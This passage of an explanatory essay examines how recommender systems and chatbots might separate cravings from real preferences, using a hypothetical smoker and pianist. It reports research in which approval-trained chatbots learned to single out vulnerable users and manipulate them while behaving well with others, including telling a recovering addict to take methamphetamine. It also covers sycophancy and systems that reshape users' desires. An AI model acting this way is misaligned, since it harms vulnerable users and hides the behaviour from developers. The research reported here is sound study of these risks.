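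|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Clip | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

She watches the clip but rates the documentary higher. A platform that knew both scores and both weights could calculate each item's enrichment and temptation. Enrichment is (3 × rating score − choice score)/2, which for the documentary is (19.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8. Temptation is (3 × choice score − rating score)/2, which for the documentary is (10.5 − 6.5)/2 = 2.

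However, we get another solution that fits equally well if we swap u and v for every item and replace each weight with one minus itself, so that c becomes 0.75 and f becomes 0.25. The documentary now has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8. Its choice score is still 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5, and its rating score is still 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5. A platform that adopted this solution would conclude that the clips are good for her and that her ratings of documentaries mostly reflect temptation.

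That could even be true of a nurse who needs half an hour of silliness after a shift but gives five stars to whatever makes her feel cultured. Her choices and ratings can't rule it out. Only the assumption that f is larger than c rules it out, and that is a normative assumption about which of her responses is closer to what she values.

Even with this assumption, the platform needs to know the size of the weights. Suppose a comedy has a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 6, while a lecture has 2 and 5. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the lecture is more enriching, with an enrichment score of 6.5 to the comedy's 6. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, the comedy would be more enriching, with 6 to the lecture's 5.

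Knowing what is enriching also isn't enough to decide what to recommend, because people ignore recommendations. One of the paper's authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* and returned it four months later, unwatched. Anwar and colleagues' system therefore estimates how likely a person is to choose each item over whatever else she could be doing, and recommends the item that leaves her with the most enrichment on average.

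For example, suppose the choice score of her alternative varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. She would accept the documentary about 7 per cent of the time and the clip about 84 per cent. If the alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 0, recommending the clip gives her an average enrichment of about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for the documentary. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 6, the documentary is the better recommendation, averaging about 6.1 against 3.5 for the clip, mainly because she will probably ignore it and go back to her books. Nicotine gum could help Mara just as the clip helps when the alternative is gambling, provided the gum is better for her than a cigarette and tempting enough to compete with one.

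Anwar and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than systems based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate most of what it needed from past choices and ratings. But the team gave most users a choice weight near 0.25 and a rating weight near 0.75, and redrew the weights of any user who broke the assumption. The simulations therefore show that the method works if the assumption is true, but provide little evidence that it is true.

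A second test used MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues used the dates of the ratings to construct a plausible history of recommendations and choices. They also assumed that ratings on a film-rating site are free of temptation, which sets f to 1. They then treated the fitted model as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their system again did best. They describe this as a success with real items and real users. Those users supplied the ratings, but none of them received the recommendations or reported whether they were better off.

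Ratings of cigarettes might not meet the assumption. If Mara rates a cigarette just after smoking it, while enjoying the relief from withdrawal, temptation could influence her rating as much as it influenced her choice to smoke. Quick reactions to a chatbot's answers may have the same problem, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up ratings contributed to a sycophantic model. The wording of the question also matters. Mara might answer 8 out of 10 to "How much did you enjoy it?" and 2 to "Are you glad you smoked it?". Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, stated preference or something else, so the designers would have to decide which question to ask.

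### Time spent and return visits

Platforms have few ratings and far more data on how long people stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

Their model divides a user into two selves. An impulsive self moves straight on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. Otherwise a reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of items in a visit is

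1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of videos she wanted to see, and the second is the number she sees after that. Suppose a video she wants is worth 6 to her, one she doesn't want is worth nothing, and she could have spent the time on something else worth 1.

| | Videos she wanted | Videos after that | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 × 5 − 1 = 49 |
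| q = 0.5, p = 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 |

Both users watch 11 videos on average. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged, so a platform couldn't tell from visit lengths which user it had, even after a million visits. If it made its videos more moreish for the second user, her visits would get longer until p reached about 0.91, when a visit would be worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she would stop coming, so the platform's results, measured by visit length, would be best just before she left.

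Asking people how satisfied they are can distinguish the two cases. In the model, once visits are long enough, satisfaction rises with their length if q is larger than p and falls if p is larger than q. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest checking whether visits get longer while fewer people come, and adding a prompt to take a break. Someone who still wants to watch will continue after the prompt, but someone who was watching only on impulse will often leave. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting such changes requires some prior idea of how a prompt affects people, which can't be learned from the data alone.

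Their model counts only what the reflective self gets as the user's welfare, which is again a normative assumption. It also leaves out how past use changes later desires, so moreishness isn't quite the same as craving. The guest who finished the crisps may not think about them again for a month. A break mainly detects people who continue without thinking. If Mara's cigarettes were in another room, she would fetch them if she craved them strongly, just as she would open a closed piano because she loves music.

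In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured how far engagement diverges from what people say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then read all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

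Overall, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets, which were also a good deal angrier, 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics, though not obviously a poor guide to everything else. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users after Twitter became X, and likewise call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people state, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

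Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. The pool contained only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what people ask for is good for them, since most people are happy to read insults about their opponents.

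A further signal is whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that each visit makes further visits more likely for a while, for two reasons. If t is the time since a visit, the visit adds this much to the rate of new ones:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

The first part comes from impulse and the second from the benefit she got. The a's measure how many further visits impulse and benefit each cause, and the b's measure how quickly each effect fades. The crucial assumption is that the effect of impulse fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂. If b₁ is 1 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day, then after three days the effect of impulse has fallen by 95 per cent and the effect of benefit by 26 per cent.

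Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, enough data on visits determines both parts. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and they say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. This exclusion is decisive for Mara because, if Robinson and Berridge are right, the sensitisation behind a craving can last for years. A system that took continued return to something as a sign of benefit would therefore mistake her craving for an interest and rank cigarettes among the most beneficial things she buys.

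### Self-imposed limits

Mara's request that her partner hide the cigarettes is evidence that she expects to smoke despite planning not to. Field experiments have examined how many people want such limits when offered them, and whether the limits work.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe a savings account for smokers in the Philippines. A smoker paid money into it for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got the money back, and if she failed, it went to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11 per cent signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and an effect remained in surprise tests after a year. Assuming the offer had no effect on people who declined it, about one in four of those who signed up stopped smoking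 because of it.

A learner could treat signing up as fairly good evidence that a smoker wants to stop, but refusing is much harder to interpret. Besides contented and overconfident smokers, the 89 per cent who refused may have included people who couldn't spare the money or who expected to fail the test. Those who expected to fail could be the smokers with the strongest cravings.

Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) offers a stricter test, because the limit cost people money. In a three-week experiment with 229 low-income workers in India, paying some of them to be sober when they took a breathalyser test reduced daytime drinking. More than half of the participants were willing to give up money to receive these incentives, which people don't usually do just to please a researcher. But a man can enjoy drinking in the evening and still want help staying sober until he finishes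 work, so a limit on daytime drinking isn't evidence that every drink is unwanted.

The most detailed experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), recorded how much about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on each app, which in most cases they couldn't immediately override. Although they had no financial incentive to do so, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

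A second random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less per day for the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, but it doesn't show whether the habit is bad. If somebody paid Mara to practise less, she might also play less for a while after the payments stopped.

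Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model. If the limits completely removed people's self-control problems, those problems directly add 22 minutes of use a day. But scrolling more today also makes scrolling more attractive tomorrow. With this habit effect included, permanently removing self-control problems would cut use by 48 minutes a day, which is their estimate of 31 per cent. They regard this as conservative, since the limits may have removed only some of the problem. The figure also depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how fast habits fade. The participants had volunteered for the study at the beginning of the coronavirus pandemic.

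Some of these limits could reflect confusion or a wish to please, as in Mariana Carrera's gym experiment. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using limits for twelve weeks, and that the people who used them tended to show signs of self-control problems on other measures too. This is a good reply, though their surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their stated ideal use.

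In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute this share of use to "digital addiction", which they define in their model as a habit combined with a self-control problem. This definition covers more than cravings, because someone can scroll for longer than she planned without any urge that would continue after she stopped enjoying it. The 31 per cent figure is also an average, so it doesn't show which hours are the problem. A recommender that discounted every hour by a third would discount a video call with a friend's new baby at the same rate as scrolling at two in the morning.

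### Trials of abstention

Researchers can also ask people to stop an activity for a while and see whether their lives improve. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues had a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone, and reported somewhat higher well-being. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less.

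A much larger study before the 2020 election found small effects. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.06 standard deviations more than people who gave it up for one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

In a similar trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, with a browser extension blocking the assistants' websites. Loneliness in the fourteen-day group fell by 0.10 of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03), enough to move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 of a standard deviation. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more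 people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being.

These results have two weaknesses. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the fourteen-day group, so the people who remained may have differed between the groups. A reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The trial also admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most, whether from need or from craving.

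Even taken at face value, the benefit of stopping is poor evidence that people crave ChatGPT. Most participants used it mainly for practical tasks. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this contact made them less lonely. People can miss out on such contact without feeling any urge to use a chatbot, because they may not have noticed what they were giving up. The trial did not find that the heaviest daily users gained most from stopping, as might be expected if craving were the main problem. The gains were larger among people who had held an account for longer, which fits the idea that ChatGPT had gradually become part of their routines.

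The same reasoning applies to the piano. If Mara stopped playing for a fortnight and spent the evenings with friends, she too might feel less lonely. That would show that playing has a drawback, and perhaps that she plays too much, but not that a craving makes her play. A trial of this kind compares two ways of living without showing why somebody lives in one of them.

Feeling worse after stopping is no better as a test. Mara would probably have a miserable fortnight without cigarettes because of withdrawal, and an unhappy one without the piano because she would miss it. A learner that looked only at her mood would conclude that both habits were good for her. It would do better to wait until withdrawal had passed, and to ask her each day how strongly she felt drawn to the thing she had given up and whether she wanted to go back to it. If she still felt a strong pull towards cigarettes but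 was glad to be without them, that would be direct evidence of a craving. The deactivation trials measured how people felt and how they spent their time, which doesn't answer that question. (Other trials have examined whether using AI systems creates attachment to them in the first place.)

### Separating Mara's two habits

Suppose Mara craves cigarettes against her interest and genuinely loves the piano. A learner with all of this evidence might see the following.

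| Signal | Smoking | Piano | What the learner has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | She chooses cigarettes more readily than she rates them | Her ratings are as high as her choices suggest | Her ratings reflect what she values more than her choices do |
| Return | She comes back every day | She comes back every day | Impulses fade faster than benefits, which is false of many cravings |
| Limits | She hides the pack, and would pay to keep it hidden | She sets none, except to rest a sore wrist | She sets limits because she expects to give in, and not to ration a pleasure or to please her partner |
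| Mood after some weeks without it | Better, once withdrawal has passed | Worse | How she feels is a guide to what is good for her, and giving up the habit didn't change something else that matters more |
| Urges while she abstains | She feels drawn to smoke and is glad not to | She feels drawn to play and wants to | She can tell how strong her urges are, and she reports her judgement honestly |

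If Mara simply likes smoking, most of these differences disappear. She would rate her cigarettes highly and look forward to starting again, and she would probably be hiding packs to ration them. The learner would have no good evidence of a craving, though smoking might still be bad for her health.

When several signals agree, the learner can be more confident, but less so than if the signals were independent, because ratings, limits and the judgements Mara reports while abstaining all give priority to what she thinks when calm. If her parents taught her to be ashamed of smoking, that shame could lower her ratings, lead her to hide the pack and make her say she is glad to have stopped, even if she enjoys smoking and loses little by it. Her mood over several months without cigarettes is a partial check, because shame is less likely to make her cheerful while she misses something she loved.

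## When the learning system shapes the desire

Mara's craving for cigarettes and her love of the piano existed before any learner observed her. But a system that chooses what she sees, or talks to her every day, can give her new desires.

Suppose an app recommends a phone game with random prizes to Mara. Playing it makes her want to play more, so she opens it more often. When the developers retrain the app on the latest data, her new enthusiasm looks like a preference she had all along, and the retrained app recommends the game sooner. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the app representing Mara's desires. Training reinforces whatever led to more play, including recommendations that did so by changing what people want.

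### Three evenings

Suppose an assistant can either get Mara to play the game each evening or leave her alone. At first she values an evening of the game at −1. After one evening her standards change, and from then on she values it at +1. She always values an evening without the game at 0. The total value of three evenings of play depends on which standards we use.

| Standards | Evening 1 | Evening 2 | Evening 3 | Total |
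|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Those she started with | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Those she ends up with | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Leaving her alone scores 0 in every row. An assistant would get her to play if it maximised the first or third total, but not if it maximised the second.

Her choices wouldn't reveal what had happened. Under the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1, she would choose the game 27 per cent of the time before the first evening and 73 per cent afterwards. A learner that saw only the later choices and assumed her tastes were fixed would conclude that the game is worth +1 to her, just as it would for someone who had always loved it.

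Suppose Mara takes up the piano instead of the game. She finds the first lesson tedious, then starts to enjoy herself. The numbers could be the same as for the game, yet most people would want the assistant to encourage the piano and not the game. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same influence can seem welcome when the same mathematics describes a different story.

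### Which of her preferences should count

Reinforcement learning usually assumes one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. The system's action a then changes both the situation s and the person, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

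where s′ and θ′ are the situation and the cognitive state that follow. The three rows of the table correspond to three objectives, each of which adds up the reward over H steps:

- real-time reward: the sum of R(step t), judged by θ at step t
- initial reward: the sum of R(step t), judged by θ at the start
- final reward: the sum of R(step t), judged by θ at the end

Many existing systems resemble one of these objectives. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to the final objective, because an answer can influence the person before she judges it. A system that learned a model of someone's preferences and then spent years optimising for that model would follow the initial objective.

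For Bob, the first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100 and each later one +100, so under the real-time objective the gains outweigh the initial loss from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, any system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The initial loss doesn't prevent this, because it occurs only once. Parfit's addict raises the same problem for the summative theory of well-being. A system could do very well on the real-time objective by giving Mara a strong desire that is easy to satisfy.

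A shorter planning horizon prevents some of this. An assistant that considered only tonight would not suggest the game to Mara, because it scores −1 tonight. But it would never suggest a first piano lesson either. Short horizons also reward clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The final objective restricts influence the least. Even with only one evening, getting Mara to play would score +1, because she would judge the evening by her changed standards.

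Relying on her initial preferences protects her from the game, but it also keeps her from the piano. If the system first met her when she was already hooked on the game, it would be rewarded for drawing her back whenever she lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The initial objective can also reward changing a person. In an example they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, because it would go by the preferences he had before he tried it.

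Carroll and colleagues also consider judging results by the preferences a person would have developed without the system, and forbidding the system to alter how those preferences develop. Under either rule, the system can't help her improve her preferences beyond what would have happened anyway, which a good piano teacher should do. Another option is to treat one set of preferences as correct, which requires a normative assumption. Their own proposal allows the system to act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Neither the game nor the piano passes, because both score −3 by the standards Mara started with. In Bob's case, too, only doing nothing passes.

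We can tell the piano from the game by Mara's original standards if she already wishes she could play the piano. Those standards then give −1 to the tedious first lesson and +1 to each evening when she can play a little, so the lessons total +1. Few people wish in advance that they were hooked on a phone game. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they only partly grasp, such as a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate music. Looking for such a wish helps with Mara's lessons, but not with someone who would love the piano and has never thought about it.

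A pure craving would be an easier case if the system measured the right thing. Suppose the game makes Mara crave it, but she still thinks each evening of it is worth −1. Then all three totals are −3, and no version of her approves. A recommender that counted each session as a reward would not detect this.

### Training on users' approval

These examples assume a system that finds the best policy for its objective, but a system trained in practice might never find that influencing users helps it meet that objective. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and four colleagues tested a related possibility in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train chatbots to win approval from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of these users were vulnerable, meaning they approved of responses that harmed them.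 In one conversation, a trained chatbot told a recovering addict called Pedro to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through his working week.

The chatbots learned to do this even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. They picked out the vulnerable users and behaved properly with the rest, which would make the problem hard to notice. A developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and having another model filter out bad responses. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

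The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on approval can learn to find and exploit users' weaknesses. It doesn't show that a chatbot can create them, because the researchers decided in advance which users would be vulnerable. The closest real-world case so far is probably ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025. Flattery is much less serious than recommending methamphetamine, but it can also win approval without helping anyone.

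### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot can change what real people want. They ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

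The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in the bond between them. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponded to this behaviour, and added or subtracted it while the model was running. A multiplier, λ, ranged from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This method is more precise than instructing a chatbot to be friendly, and participants couldn't easily override it through conversation. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

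The table compares the warmer versions (λ above 0) with the colder ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Difference for warmer versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
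| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Over the month, people came to like the warmer versions less but grew more attached to them. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The gap narrowed partly because people tired of the warmer versions and partly because they came to like the colder ones more. People in every group grew sadder about conversations ending, by about 2 points a week, and the increase was steeper with warmer versions. They also came to feel less understood. Four weeks with a warmer version had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

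Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, which is on the rising part of the curve. So if a company made its next chatbot slightly warmer and asked users after one conversation whether they liked it, they would probably say yes.

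The result for future companionship matters most here. Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, so the 5.8-point difference is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people say they want. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, so the change seems to need repetition. If people then seek out warmer chatbots, their choices will become evidence that they prefer them. But the trial doesn't show this whole loop, because the researchers set the dose and no system was learning from the participants. Williams and colleagues did test a system that learned from its users, but those users were simulated.

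Kirk and colleagues interpret their findings as wanting separating from liking, as in theories of addiction. They classify 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people's sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. Random variation alone would put some people in that group, so comparing the versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one. The figure was one in 11 for warm conversations about personal matters compared with cold ones about politics.

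Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting, though. People can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The trial also fixed how often they talked to it, so nobody observed whether they would have sought it out more than they meant to. At the end, 44 per cent chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds of doing so were about twice those after a single conversation. But people also said goodbye to the coldest version at a high rate, so this may partly be politeness.

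### Whether chatbot use can be an addiction

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people reported addictive chatbot use. They identified three types: immersion in role-played stories (125 cases), attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner (86), and endless questions and answers (13). In their view, all three types involve users being able to get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

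They used the psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of six components of behavioural addiction as their standard. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described preoccupation, 32 per cent conflict with other parts of life, 23 per cent failed attempts to cut down, 19 per cent distress when not using the chatbot, and 14 per cent use that altered the person's mood. The symptoms they report don't include the sixth component, tolerance, which is the need for more and more to get the same effect. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt stress that only the chats relieved.

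A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, is more sceptical. It examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the team concluded people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, an attached person wants to be near the other, turns to them in distress, relies on them for the security to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Sadness at parting meets only the last of these criteria. Addiction has different criteria, such as losing control of a habit or continuing it despite real harm, and relying on a chatbot for reassurance needn't involve either.

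The review team had lost its original search records and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which isn't exhaustive, and two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. The review covered work only up to 2025, so it doesn't assess Shen and colleagues' study. But its warning about loose terms is fair. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which a questionnaire found light to moderate dependence in 76 per cent. A questionnaire that finds dependence in three-quarters of users is probably picking up a lot of ordinary reliance.

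The Reddit study can't settle the dispute, because Shen and colleagues selected people who considered themselves addicted. Its percentages therefore don't show how common such problems are among chatbot users. No one examined the people who posted, either. Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, nevertheless told UBC News, in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), that AI addiction is a growing problem which some researchers deny. The study is good evidence that some people struggle to stop and that their work or relationships suffer, but it is no evidence that the problem is growing. The university also notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

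Distress at losing a chatbot is particularly hard to interpret. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal, but people also grieve when a friend moves away. The replacements they accept may reveal more. Some role-players in the Reddit study said that writing, drawing or gaming helped them cut down, while people attached to a companion chatbot benefited most from relationships with other people. This suggests that many of them wanted stories or company, and that the chatbot was the easiest way to get either. A system that learned only from their hours of use would infer that they valued the chatbot itself.

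A diagnosis of addiction matters less for a learning system than for a doctor, because someone can have a craving without meeting the criteria for an addiction. Repeatedly deleting and reinstalling an app is good evidence that a person is conflicted about using it. But the person who did this also described the chats as the only exciting thing left in life, so it is unclear whether the pull would outlast the enjoyment, as a craving would.

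### When the system also shapes endorsement

If a system can create desires, we might ask whether people endorse those desires. Philosophers already worry that one person can manipulate what another endorses, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people every day makes this a practical problem.

In the four-week trial, warmer versions moved people's view of the chatbot 14.5 points along a scale from tool to friend. They also raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points, although most participants still didn't believe it. People may endorse a habit because of beliefs like these. Suppose Mara talks to a companion app every night and says she is glad to, because she thinks it is a friend who would miss her. Her endorsement is sincere, but her reason for it is a belief she got from using the app. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI, a company that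 offers chatbot characters, showed to people who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, at every level from momentary urges to identity and values. If so, a person's higher-order desires aren't a fixed standard for judging her other desires. Kanwal and Tran still want people to endorse on reflection how an AI system changes them, but they also require that people's beliefs be well grounded and that the system not manipulate them. This is better than relying on endorsement alone, though somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation.

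Making endorsement the training target would bring back the original problem. Suppose the companion app asks Mara every month whether she is glad she uses it, and its training rewards a yes. She says no in the first month, the app then persuades her that she needs it, and she says yes in the second and third. With −1 for a no and +1 for a yes, the total is +1, the same as for the game. Her answers would be better evidence if they did not affect the app's training, but even then the app might have shaped them by accident.

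Relying on what Mara endorsed before she started using the app would avoid this, but it would also rule out welcome changes that she couldn't have foreseen. A comparison with similar people who don't have the app could show how far it had shifted her views, but not whether the shift was good. Good influences also change what people endorse, as when a piano teacher's pupils come to endorse practice more strongly than other people do.

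It may help to see whether Mara's endorsement lasts after she has spent time away and learned how the change came about. She would probably still love the piano after finding out that her teacher had chosen easy, catchy pieces to get her interested, but she might not still be fond of the app after finding out that the company had set its warmth at the level that kept most people coming back. If she were, that would count in favour of the app, but not decisively, since months of nightly conversation could also have changed what she regards as a good reason to leave.

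## Ways of correcting learned preferences

Suppose a system has watched Mara for a year and concluded that she values cigarettes about as much as the piano. If she smokes out of craving, that conclusion is wrong. The system's designers could try to correct it by discarding some of her choices, working out what she would choose if she were wiser, or giving the system a target other than her preferences. They could also accept that the system will remain uncertain, and have it act in ways that do little harm if it is mistaken.

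### Laundering preferences

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that moral decisions should count only people's "true" preferences. Someone's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism or envy.

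Harsanyi's test is an informed-desire theory with an extra condition about the person's state of mind, and the result in Mara's case depends mostly on that condition. At midnight, with a pack in front of her, she is arguably in the wrong state to choose. The test would then discard her midnight choices and keep her choice to spend evenings at the piano.

The difficulty is deciding which state of mind is the right one. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A law student who decides after a concert to become a musician isn't calm, but she may be right. Harsanyi could reply that a state of mind is unsuitable only if it distorts a person's reasoning. That is a better standard than calmness, but to apply it a learner would need to know how the student's state of mind affects her reasoning, which a record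 of her choices doesn't show.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* accepts Harsanyi's argument for moving from actual to informed preferences, but claims that the same argument leads to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters. If we correct Mara's preferences because acting on them makes her worse off, we seem to already have a standard for "worse off" and could use it directly. The paper allows that in practice it may usually be best to go by people's preferences.

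The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering "laundering". *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, starts by pointing out that a moral theory that looks only at how far people get what they want can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging his sadism. Goodin later applied the idea to smoking. He argued that officials may sometimes override a preference if it rests on a mistake about what is at stake, if it is about to change, if the person would rather not have it, or if somebody else, such as an advertiser, gave it to her.

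If Mara wants to stop smoking, her preference for cigarettes fails at least one of these tests. Her preference for the piano probably passes them all, unless she has it because her mother made her practise, in which case it fails the last one. Whoever does the laundering therefore has to decide how many tests a preference may fail. Goodin would reply that all the tests concern the person's own beliefs and wishes, so an official can't discard a preference merely because he disapproves of it. This is a real safeguard, but an official who disapproves of smoking will probably look harder for signs that smokers are mistaken.

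### Keeping the choices made under good conditions

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel try to filter choices without assuming that people have true preferences. They divide a choice situation into the options and the "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect what someone chooses but that a helper has no reason to care about, such as the time of the decision or the order of a list. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available.

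Suppose Mara can choose a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing. Sometimes she decides in the morning what she will have that night, and sometimes she decides at midnight with the pack in sight.

| Options | Her choice in the morning | Her choice at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette or gum | Gum | Cigarette |
| Cigarette or nothing | Nothing | Cigarette |
| Gum or nothing | Gum | Gum |
| All three | Gum | Cigarette |

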